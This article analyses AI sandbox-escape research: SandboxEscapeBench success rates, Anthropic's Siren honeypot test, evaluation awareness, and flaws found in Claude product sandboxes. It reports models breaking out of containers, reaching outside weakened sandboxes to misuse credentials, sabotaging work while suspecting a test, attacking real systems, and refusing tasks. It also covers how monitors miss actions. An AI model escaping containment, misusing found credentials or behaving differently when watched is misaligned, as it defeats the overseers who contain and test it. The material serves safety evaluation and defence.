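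The transcripts suggest that GPT-5.2 also failed because it refused or gave up. It refused at the start on 4 of the 18 tasks and at some point in about 46% of its runs. In 92% of its failed runs, it stopped using its tools before the budget ran out, whereas Opus 4.5 never gave up early. For the GPT models that often refused, the paper's appendix attributes a large fraction of failures to these refusals, many of which were demands for proof of authorisation.

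These explanations have different consequences for containment. If GPT-5.2 lacks the skill to escape, it is less dangerous whoever uses it. If it has the skill but declines to use it, its score will stay low only until somebody persuades it, retrains it or misleads it about what it is doing. The researchers often saw models refuse in one message and then carry on with the task, which shows how weak a refusal can be.

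An average-case evaluator can reasonably count a refusal as a run without an escape, because ordinary users benefit from refusals too. A worst-case evaluator should treat a refused run more like missing data. To estimate the model's ability, the evaluator would need to test a version trained without refusals, or at least compare the model with similar ones that keep trying.

Refusals are also hard to count. About 36% of GPT-5.5's runs contained refusal-like language, but most of it came after the model had broken its sandbox so badly that it could no longer do anything. Those later messages had no effect on its score. Searching the transcripts for apologies would have made GPT-5.5 look much more reluctant than it was.

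### No escape at a small budget

Success rates rose approximately log-linearly with the number of tokens a model could use, so each tenfold increase in that number added about the same amount to the success rate.

This smooth average can hide abrupt changes in individual tasks. Suppose that a model always fails task $i$ with fewer than $\tau_i$ tokens and always succeeds with more. With a budget of $T$ tokens, its success rate across $n$ tasks is the share of tasks whose threshold is within the budget:

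$$s(T) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \tau_i \le T\,\}\bigr|.$$

If the thresholds are spread out, $s(T)$ rises gradually across the tasks even though each one jumps from 0% to 100%. But a company's own container may have one particular weakness with a threshold of three million tokens. A hundred tests with two million tokens each would then find nothing.

The researchers warn against ruling out a vulnerability because no model found it within, for example, 100,000 tokens. The number of runs also matters. Even when a model failed all five runs of a task, the paper's 95% interval for its success rate reached 0.43.

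The original limit of 2.5 million tokens may have affected the harder tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, and that agents use millions of tokens on hour-long tasks. The tasks on levels 4 and 5 would take an expert between half an hour and two hours, so the limit could have stopped some runs shortly before they would have succeeded.

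In other tests by AISI, about 8% of narrow cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them, and some needed 50 million. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI says that if the success rate is still rising when an evaluation stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

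A fixed limit can also make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and other fields. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A sandbox that holds in a test with a small budget may therefore be less safe with a new model than the test suggests.

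An attacker can use tokens on one long run or on many short ones. In some SandboxEscapeBench tasks, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the model needed to do a minimum amount of work to succeed. Splitting the tokens among shorter runs would have wasted them. In other tasks, the number of tokens used by successful runs varied widely, so an attacker might do better to start again several times.

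McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped least in tasks with a persistent environment, where the agent's earlier actions change what it finds later. A container is such an environment. But an attacker with enough money can make many long attempts, so a worst-case report has to state both the tokens per run and the number of runs.

Extra tokens are also likely to help with escape, because the agent can check whether it has succeeded by trying to read the file outside the container. AISI found that extra compute helped most where agents could test their work and little where feedback was weak or absent.

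### Claude Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens

Soon after releasing the benchmark, the researchers tested five newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on every task. The table gives per-run success rates from the paper's appendix, which lists GPT-5 at 0.49 instead of 0.50.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs |
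|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
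| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Models did better on level 5 than on level 4, although the human experts had mostly expected the opposite. Both level 4 tasks involve orchestration, while two of the three level 5 tasks involve the kernel. Perhaps the models' training data covers famous kernel flaws more than the less common orchestration mistakes, but this is a guess, since the two levels have only five tasks in total.

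Mythos Preview attempted each of the 18 tasks five times. It succeeded in 76 of the 90 runs (84%), and it succeeded at least once on all 18 tasks. The 84% is more relevant to a company whose agent gets one chance in a monitored session, but an attacker who can start many sessions needs only one of them to work.

The 100% was partly luck. On one level 4 task, Mythos Preview succeeded in one of five runs. If its true success rate there was 20%, it had about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs. The same calculation for all 18 tasks, using the observed rates, gives about a 60% chance that it would again succeed at least once on every task if the experiment were repeated. Five runs per task are too few to estimate these rates well, so the true chance could be considerably higher or lower. But even with one task unsolved, Mythos Preview would have done far better than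 any earlier model.

In all 14 failed runs, the sandbox crashed after the model attempted an attack that broke something it needed to run commands. Crashes accounted for 47% to 65% of the failures of three newer models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The original tests had no such crashes. The researchers think this is because weaker models and shorter runs were less likely to reach the complicated attacks that cause them.

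SandboxEscapeBench counts a crash as a failure because in a real deployment it would attract attention and stop the agent. That fits the paper's threat model, but only if someone investigates the crash. If a company's system replaces the broken container without alerting anyone, the agent gets another attempt. A crash can also do damage. In 18 of the 75 crashed runs, the whole virtual machine became unresponsive, which could interrupt other people's work on a shared machine.

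Crashes also make it difficult to tell where ability levels off. On the harder tasks, success stopped rising as the token budget grew, but the researchers consider this inconclusive because crashes largely caused the plateau. Mythos Preview never failed a run in which its sandbox stayed intact, so this benchmark provides no example of a weakness that it couldn't use.

The jump from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview involves both a different model and a larger budget, since Mythos Preview had 100 million tokens, 40 times as many as Opus 4.5. The budget can't explain the whole jump, because Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 also had 100 million tokens and succeeded in only about two-thirds of their runs. In a separate set of cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even with 2.5 million tokens.

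Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, so SandboxEscapeBench has little room left to distinguish the stronger models that have followed. A later model could score higher per run by crashing its sandbox less often, but that would be fairly narrow progress. Measuring broader progress would require harder tasks or a stronger sandbox.

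### Four escape routes the researchers hadn't intended

While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four ways to reach the flag without using the intended weakness. In two cases, a model logged in with the virtual machine's default credentials. In the other two, the model exploited a second known flaw in the kernel. The researchers closed the login routes and changed the settings of the two kernel tasks.

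These routes make scores harder to interpret. If a level 5 task has an unnoticed level 3 shortcut, solving it is weak evidence that a model can do level 5 work. The researchers later used another model to check transcripts for unintended solutions, and found some among the Claude models on a small set of tasks. They saw these as evidence of ability, which is fair, although such a solution doesn't show that the model could have used the intended route.

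A model that fails to escape has found neither the intended route nor an unintended one, so a failure is in one respect easier to interpret than a success. But the model may have failed for reasons unrelated to the weakness, such as a refusal or a crash.

The shortcuts are arguably more informative about containment than the planned tasks. The two login routes involved the virtual machine, the intended secure outer layer. Security specialists built it and prepared for models to attack it, yet they still left a default credential in place. The models could never reach real infrastructure, but a company with less expertise and no expectation of attack will probably leave more such gaps.

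A tester who checked only the intended weakness in each container would have missed all four shortcuts. The models found them because they were free to try any way of reaching the flag, as a real attacker would be.

### Containers and virtual machines

The researchers recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. (Docker is the most familiar software for running containers.) Giving each container only the privileges it needs addresses the misconfigurations, and installing updates promptly addresses the known bugs.

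They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which cautions that a shared kernel is generally not a strong security boundary between standard containers by itself. The NCSC recommends virtual machines as a minimum, with a container inside each one to remove network access and other privileges the software doesn't need. Microsoft also doesn't consider a shared kernel a sufficient boundary when hostile customers' software might run side by side.

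SandboxEscapeBench shows that strong models can escape from containers with known weaknesses, but the researchers didn't test a fully updated container with tight settings. The benchmark therefore supports the advice to use a virtual machine less directly than its success rates might suggest. The better argument is that people make configuration mistakes and install updates late, and the benchmark shows that a capable model can take advantage when they do.

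The benchmark also doesn't show how well virtual machines would hold, because none of its tasks asks a model to break out of one. The newer *AgentEscapeBench* covers Docker, the Chromium web browser's sandbox, and Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines. A model writes a program to break out, and the test runs it in a fresh virtual machine to check whether it escapes. This design could help show how much harder the stronger boundaries are to escape.

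### From ability to likelihood

The researchers caution against reading their results as the likelihood of a break-in at a company that defends its systems. An agent escapes only if its container has a usable weakness, it tries to get out, and the attempt succeeds. Let $W$ be the presence of a weakness, $A$ an attempt and $E$ an escape. Then

$$P(E) = P(W)\;P(A \mid W)\;P(E \mid W, A).$$

SandboxEscapeBench sets the first two factors to 1, because the researchers add the weakness and tell the model to escape. It estimates only the third factor, with minimal monitoring, which probably makes success more likely than in a well-defended company.

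Suppose that the company with 2.5 million agent sessions a year runs 2% of them in containers with a known weakness, that an agent tries to escape in one session out of 1,000, and that 84% of attempts in those containers succeed. The company should then expect 42 escapes a year, even though the chance in any one session is about 0.0017%.

If every session uses the same container settings, there is a 98% chance that no session has the weakness and a 2% chance that all of them do. The expected number is still 42, but the company will probably have either none or about 2,100. It could find out which by inspecting the shared settings once, and this would be far quicker than waiting to observe escapes.

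These invented numbers assume that nobody is trying to increase the risk. An outside attacker can push $P(A \mid W)$ close to 1 by hijacking the agent and raise $P(W)$ by looking for companies with poorly configured containers. Most of the protection then has to come from making the third factor small, but it was 84% with Mythos Preview.

When no attacker is involved, $P(A \mid W)$ depends on the model's own behaviour. SandboxEscapeBench can't estimate it because every model was told to escape. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models ordinary work in weakened sandboxes to see whether they would leave without being told to.

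## Siren: giving models a reason to leave a weakened sandbox

Siren, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani published in November 2026, is Anthropic's test of whether an agent will leave a faulty sandbox when nobody has told it to. The agent gets routine work in a sandbox with a hole, and something outside would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of these scenarios but rarely misused what they found. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment.

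Models are getting better at finding unknown software flaws. Anthropic's researchers therefore want to know whether an agent will try to escape its sandbox, as well as whether the sandbox is strong enough to hold it, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic створила пастку для ШІ-агентів, щоб перевірити їхню схильність порушувати правила* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a WIRED report. Claude Mythos Preview had already solved every task in SandboxEscapeBench at least once when told to escape.

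### How Anthropic builds a scenario

Anthropic prepared 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes, including Linux namespaces (a kernel feature that gives a program a restricted view of the machine), containers and virtual machines. In *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, Faisal (2026) describes how each scenario gives the agent an everyday software development or operations task. Just outside the sandbox is a credential, a file or a simulated internet service that would make the task easier. The instructions may also contain "tempters", such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure.

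The instructions do not tell or permit the agent to leave the sandbox. Combining the parts produced more than 1,700 scenarios, which are fixed, so every model faces the same test. The weakened sandboxes run inside a hardened one that keeps escaped agents away from real systems.

Suppose an agent has to find out why a nightly backup keeps failing, and its instructions require the backup to work by morning. It learns from the logs that the backup server is rejecting an expired password, but nobody has given the agent a new one. Because of a configuration mistake, the agent can open a folder that belongs to the machine outside the sandbox and contains an administrator's password. The agent can report that it needs a valid password, or it can look in the folder.

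### Reaching outside, using what is there, and misaligned use

Siren records whether an agent reaches outside the boundary, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether that use is misaligned. A failed attempt still counts as reaching outside. Use is misaligned if no reasonable reading of the task would allow it.

In the backup example, opening the folder would count as reaching outside, and logging in with the administrator's password would probably count as misaligned use. If the folder also contained a public manual for the backup software, following the manual would count as using outside material, but a grader might well consider that reasonable.

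Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards that ship with its products. The four newer models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

Press reports emphasised different outcomes. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes WIRED as saying that the newer models "fell for the honeypot" at a rate of 0.6–1.6%. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) also leads with the lower figures, but describes them more precisely as the share of tests in which models misappropriated credentials or files. The headline of *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) uses the highest rate of reaching outside the sandbox.

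Reaching outside is the more relevant failure for judging containment, because the boundary has failed once an agent gets past it, whatever the agent does next. Even a password that the agent has only read is in its working text, where a later planted instruction could use it. Misaligned use measures the model's restraint after the boundary has failed. About 2% to 8% of the scenarios in which the newer models reached outside ended in misaligned use.

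A separate escape evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios showed a similar improvement between models. According to Faisal, Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

O'Rahilly told WIRED that Anthropic had added training against rule-breaking to its supervised data and a few reinforcement learning environments, which "could be a driving factor" in the improvement. He added that models reason about a temptation before acting on it, so smarter models may show more restraint partly because they reason better. But *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not fully established the cause.

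If the training closely resembled Siren, the newer models might have learned to resist this kind of scenario without becoming equally restrained in other situations. The second evaluation counts somewhat against that explanation. It would be stronger evidence if another organisation had designed it without knowing what Anthropic trained on.

### The wording of the task

Anthropic varied the instructions to see what made models reach outside the sandbox. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Other instructions gave the model wide powers over its machine, or asked for a thorough search and an account of everything it had checked. Removing that text lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models, a large change given that the newer models' overall rates were only 21–32%.

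Some agents may therefore have reached outside the sandbox because they misunderstood what they were allowed to do. An agent with broad authority over a machine could reasonably think it was allowed to use any folder there, especially if someone had asked it to search everywhere. Siren's separate category for misaligned use helps distinguish that agent from one that uses a password it plainly has no right to.

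Developers often tell agents to be thorough because it improves their work, but an instruction like that can be riskier than a deadline if the sandbox has a hole. A company could check its standing instructions for such wording without running any tests.

### Rules, a reporting tool and auto mode

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried several ways to reduce the behaviour. The simplest was to name the type of sandbox and list six rules in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. One rule was to stop and say so if the task needed something the model hadn't received.

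Another was to give the model a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. The agent with the broken backup could then report the exposed folder instead of having to choose between using it and giving up on the task. The reports could also make the sandbox safer if somebody reads them and fixes the faults.

| Measure | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Sandbox type and six rules stated | Fell by 68–96% in every model |
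| Reporting tool | Fell by 7–33 percentage points |
| Rules, reporting tool and auto mode together | Fell to 0–3.7% of scenarios |

The first row gives the reduction relative to each model's starting rate, and the second gives percentage points, so the two rows are not directly comparable. For example, a fall from 32% to 25% is 7 percentage points, or a 22% relative reduction.

With the rules stated, the newer models reached outside the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. They started at 21% or more, so their rates must have fallen by roughly 90% or more. The 68% reduction must therefore be for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, which means the rules helped least with one of the two models where they were most needed.

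Siren doesn't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall", because Anthropic deliberately broke all the walls in the test. A sound sandbox would have kept the agent with the backup task out of the folder with or without the rules. Rules also work only if the model obeys them, so they might do little to restrain an agent that follows a planted instruction to ignore them. According to 杨, Anthropic says these measures don't replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws.

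Auto mode, the automated check on an agent's actions in Claude Code, doesn't depend on the agent's obedience in the same way. Anthropic tested it on records of Siren scenarios that had ended in misaligned use. Cross reports that auto mode blocked the first command that read or fetched the restricted material in 96–100% of these cases.

That implies a miss rate of 4% at most, compared with 17% and 81% in earlier tests of auto mode on actions that went beyond a user's request. Siren's cases may have been easier to judge. A command that reads a file outside the sandbox can be recognised from the command alone, but a command to cancel a job looks the same whether or not the job belongs to the user. Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode. If the published figures come from after the tuning, they may overstate how well the check would work on unfamiliar scenarios. Apollo Research avoided this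 problem in its tests by withholding some attacks from Anthropic.

The newer models probably had few cases of misaligned use. A rate of 0.6–1.6% across 1,700 scenarios is only 10 to 27 cases, so a single miss could lower the catch rate to about 90–96%. For Mythos 5, the same calculation gives about 440 cases.

These were also offline replays, in which the check judged actions that an agent had already taken. A replay can show whether auto mode would have stopped the first bad command, but not what the agent would have done next. In a live session, the agent might give up on the password or find a less obvious route to the same folder.

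With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. How much a zero proves depends on how independent the scenarios are, as with the 720 prompt-injection attempts on Claude Code. The 95% upper bound on the rate of misaligned use is about 0.18% if all 1,700 scenarios are independent, but 10.9% if every scenario in the same sandbox has the same outcome.

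### Between the average and the worst case

Siren has features of both average-case and worst-case evaluation. Its rates are averages over a set of scenarios, but Anthropic selected scenarios that strongly tempt the model, and such scenarios are presumably far rarer in ordinary work.

Let $L$ be the event that a session contains both a weakness and a lure like Siren's. Let $r_L$ be the rate of misaligned use in such sessions and $r_0$ the rate in all other sessions. The everyday rate is

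$$R_{\text{avg}} = P(L)\,r_L + \bigl(1-P(L)\bigr)\,r_0.$$

Siren at best estimates $r_L$, and it doesn't measure how often sessions contain such an opening. Suppose a company runs 2.5 million sessions a year and one in 10,000 contains an opening. Of those 250 sessions, it should expect four to involve misaligned use at the newer models' highest rate, or about 65 at Mythos 5's rate. If one session in a hundred contained an opening, it should expect a hundred times as many cases at either rate.

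The company could investigate that separately by inspecting its sandboxes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of its internal evaluations. The review found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach something it wasn't supposed to. Models had used misconfigurations, but without compromising any system outside the sandbox. This supports Siren's design, because an agent in real work seems more likely to come across a misconfigured sandbox than to break out of a sound one.

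Even $r_L$ depends on the choice of scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated situations in which models would sabotage work or assist fraud. They caution that the details of their scenarios often suited the models used in the search. A low rate for another model might only mean that they hadn't found the version that would tempt it. The same would apply to Siren if Anthropic had refined its lures by trying them on older models.

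Siren also doesn't measure the worst case. Nobody revises a lure after a model resists it, and no attacker tries to persuade the agent that it has permission. If someone planted a convincing note from an administrator in the backup logs, the newer models might use the password far more often than 1.6% of the time.

### From whether a model can escape to whether it will

O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe the change as a move from "can it escape" to "will it?". As models get closer to always escaping when told to, the risk from an agent that nobody has hijacked depends increasingly on whether it tries to escape.

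Two models that are equally able to get out of a sandbox can also pose very different risks. Mythos 5 misused outside material about 16 times as often as the worst of the newer models, although those models were presumably at least as capable of getting out in many cases. A test that measured only ability might have ranked a newer model as more dangerous than Mythos 5.

But a measurement of tendency holds under fewer conditions than a measurement of ability. A model that can use a flaw is likely to remain able to, whereas a few sentences in the system prompt changed how often models reached outside the sandbox by 68–96%, so a company that writes its own prompts can't assume Anthropic's rates apply to it. Tendency also matters much less once an attacker has hijacked the agent, so developers still need to test ability.

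Commentators interpret the gap between looking and misusing differently. In *When an agent can escape*, the pseudonymous writer claudenews (2026) is reassured that prompts and a reporting tool can correct models' behaviour, but worries that safety may then depend on nudging models that don't really understand the boundary. Siren's result for the rules fits both readings. The models may have understood the boundary once someone explained it, or they may have followed six specific instructions that wouldn't cover a new situation.

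### When a model suspects a test

The most serious objection to Siren is that models may recognise or suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A password just beyond a convenient hole looks like bait. If newer models behave well because they recognise the bait, their low rates won't carry over to real sandboxes. According to claudenews, Anthropic cautions that the newer models may be more careful because they suspect a test.

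Models can work out a lot about their surroundings. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK's AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Models can also recognise individual benchmarks. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

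Models find more realistic tests harder to recognise, but the temptation to misbehave can still reveal that a scenario is a test. AISI built a tool for simulating the environments in which Anthropic's models do research. When the institute ran real deployment tasks through it, models couldn't reliably distinguish the results from the original data, but they could still recognise the safety-relevant scenarios to some extent. Testers can make the temptation weaker to hide it, but the test then has to be much larger to catch rare misbehaviour.

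In its system cards, Anthropic estimates how often awareness of being tested affects its models' choices. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compiles the shares of transcripts that scored this high, and its list includes three of the models with Siren results.

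| Model | Transcripts where awareness shaped a choice | Misaligned use in Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 0.6–1.6% |

Mythos 5.1 misused outside material at least eight times as often as Opus 5.5, but their awareness scores were almost the same, so the amount of awareness doesn't seem to explain the difference. The scores come from other tests, though, and Siren's scenarios may be easier or harder to recognise.

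A rough calculation gives some idea of how much awareness could hide. Let $a$ be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, $r_s$ its rate of misaligned use in those scenarios, and $r_u$ its rate in the rest. The measured rate is

$$r = a\,r_s + (1-a)\,r_u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_u \le \frac{r}{1-a}.$$

The model's measured rate was 1.6%, and it suspected a test in 43% of scenarios. Even if it behaved perfectly in all of those, its rate in the other scenarios could be at most 2.8%. For that rate to be as high as Mythos 5's 25.8%, the model would have to suspect a test in 94% of scenarios and behave perfectly in all of them.

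This is moderately reassuring, but the scenarios that look most like a test may also be the most tempting. If so, the model's good behaviour in the less tempting ones would be weak evidence of what it would do if it met a strong temptation in real work and believed the situation was real.

cheema's main complaint is that the system card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Evidence from other tests points in both directions. On the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports what happened after adding one line to a honeypot task that models could complete by cheating. The line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

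Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did cheat on a coding task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't designed as a trap. A model might therefore become good at avoiding traps without becoming equally honest in general. peralice calls the work very tentative, though, and one such task is too few for a firm conclusion.

O'Rahilly, by contrast, told WIRED that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. An alignment assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 also suggests this. Researchers recreated an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test, and put Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the same position. Both models sometimes did harm, but only after stating that the environment was simulated.

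These findings may reflect two different beliefs. A model that thinks someone is grading its conduct has a reason to behave well, as Fable 5.2 did after reading the added line. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may conclude that nobody can get hurt, and so find a harmful action easier to justify. A Siren scenario could prompt either belief. Siren will understate how badly a model would behave in real work if the model thinks someone is judging it, and may overstate this if the model thinks the password is imaginary.

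Reading the model's reasoning won't settle which belief it is acting on. In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that claim as too strong, because the only evidence was what Claude had said it believed. Suspecting a test also doesn't reliably make a model behave well. In one of the sabotage scenarios that Lynch and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight.

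According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they also disagree on whether later models behaved better because of training or because they knew about the evaluation. Siren's results are compatible with a mixture of the two. The similar awareness scores of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 favour training as the larger cause, but they can't settle the question because, as peralice's experiment shows, two models can react very differently to the same evidence of a test.

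### What malware analysts do about programs that hide

Security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They run suspicious programs in sandboxes to see what the programs do, but malicious programs check for signs of a sandbox and behave harmlessly if they find any. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from malware analysis to AI agents. An agent with tools can inspect files, running programs and the clock, any of which might reveal that it is being tested.

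Aonzo and colleagues don't claim that agents are malware. Malware hides because its author designed it to, whereas an agent might behave differently under test because of its training or the wording of a prompt, without any lasting goal. Their argument depends only on the possibility that an agent can detect the test and change its behaviour as a result. They describe the evidence that AI systems do this as preliminary and mostly from controlled experiments.

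They recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the test environment, with different tools, logging and response times, and reporting the worst result instead of the average. This brings some worst-case thinking into a test of tendency. If a model behaves well in one version and badly in another that differs only in its logging, the good result was probably a reaction to the test.

In a test like Siren, an average can hide large differences between sandboxes. If its 1,700 scenarios were spread evenly across 26 sandboxes, each sandbox would have about 65. An overall failure rate of 1.6% could then mean one failure in most sandboxes, or 27 failures in a single sandbox and none in the others. In the second case, a company using that sandbox would face a failure rate of about 41%.

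The worst result is partly luck, because it is the highest of many small samples. If every sandbox had the same true failure rate of 1.6%, the worst of the 26 would still usually have three or four failures in 65 scenarios, or about 5–6%. An evaluator should run the worst setup again with new scenarios before concluding that it is worse than the rest.

Another recommendation is what Aonzo and colleagues call shadow execution. The agent works with services like those it would use in production, but the evaluator holds back any action that couldn't be undone. The evaluator then compares how the agent behaves in this setup and in the standard test. For example, the agent with the backup task could work on a copy of the real backup system, where logging in with the administrator's password would appear to succeed but have no effect. This would remove some of the clues that a simulated service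 provides, although the agent might still notice that its actions had no consequences.

Aonzo and colleagues would also treat repeated checks of the environment as a sign of risk. On that view, the newer models' 21–32% rate of reaching outside deserves attention even though misaligned use was rare, because an agent that keeps exploring a boundary learns about it. But good engineers also check their environment, and an agent that never did so would be poor at diagnosing a failed backup. A monitor that raised an alarm at every check would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

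Finally, they recommend repeating adversarial tests at unpredictable times after deployment. Siren runs before release, when a model has the most reason to expect a test. A company could place a harmless fake password outside the sandbox of an agent doing real work and record whether the agent ever touched it. Because the work would be real, the agent would have fewer clues that it was being tested, and over time the company would learn how often its own agents look outside the sandbox.

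## Anthropic's three containment designs and the flaws found in them

Anthropic deliberately puts holes in Siren's sandboxes, but the sandboxes in its products have had unintended ones. Outside researchers and the company's own staff found these between mid-2025 and July 2026. In most cases the core isolation technology worked as designed, and the products failed for other reasons, such as trusting a project's files too early or approving a service that an attacker could misuse.

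### A different boundary for each kind of user

Anthropic described its three designs in May 2026. Its chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, software that intercepts a program's requests to the kernel, handles most of them, and passes on only a few. An escape would threaten Anthropic's systems and other customers more than the user's computer, so most of the security work before launch was conventional, such as configuring the network and controlling access between internal services.

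Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, and the developer has to switch on its operating-system sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026. By default, Claude can ask to run a command outside the sandbox if the command fails inside, and if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and carries on without it. Companies can change both defaults. The sandbox doesn't cover connectors to other programs or "hooks", which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session. Anthropic recommends putting the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary when nobody is approving its actions.

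Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work, and most of its users can't judge a shell command. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement, and chose a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user picks a folder to share with it and can make the folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a more limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately.

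| Design | What it protects | What remains exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | The user's computer, Anthropic's systems and other customers | Data the user brings into the session | No lasting workspace or access to local files |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Files outside the project from changes; unapproved network destinations | The project, and by default almost anything readable on the computer | The developer has to judge exceptions |
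| Local virtual machine (Cowork) | The rest of the computer | The shared folder and connected services | A full virtual machine has to start; security software can't see inside |

Anthropic's comparison lists Claude Code's blast radius as the local workspace. That is accurate for changes to files but too narrow for data theft, because sandboxed commands can read far more than they can write.

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so no outside program could grant it an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find out why. So Anthropic moved the agent's control program out and left only code execution inside. It says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code. Anthropic also moved local connectors out, partly because some of them had to work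 with programs on the host. Users and administrators now have to treat those connectors like any other software they install.

Isolation also made it harder for companies to monitor their employees' computers. Their security software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what Claude was doing in it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which helps with investigations but doesn't allow live monitoring.

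### Project settings that acted too early

Before Claude Code starts work in a folder, it asks whether the user trusts the folder. Anthropic says three flaws reported between mid-2025 and January 2026 let a project's files take effect before the user had agreed. A developer who downloaded a stranger's repository to review a proposed change could run the stranger's code just by starting Claude Code there, because it processed the project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

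In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three flaws that seem to be the same ones. They reported each flaw privately before publishing.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A project's hooks ran without separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| A project could approve its own connectors | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
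| A project's settings could expose the user's Anthropic access key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

The two accounts differ on the first flaw. Anthropic says the hook ran before the trust prompt appeared. In Donenfeld and Vanunu's test, it ran after they accepted the prompt, which hadn't warned them that the project's commands would start automatically. Both accounts say the other two flaws could be exploited without the user's consent. The third could also affect people who had never opened the project, since a stolen key might give access to files shared by a whole team.

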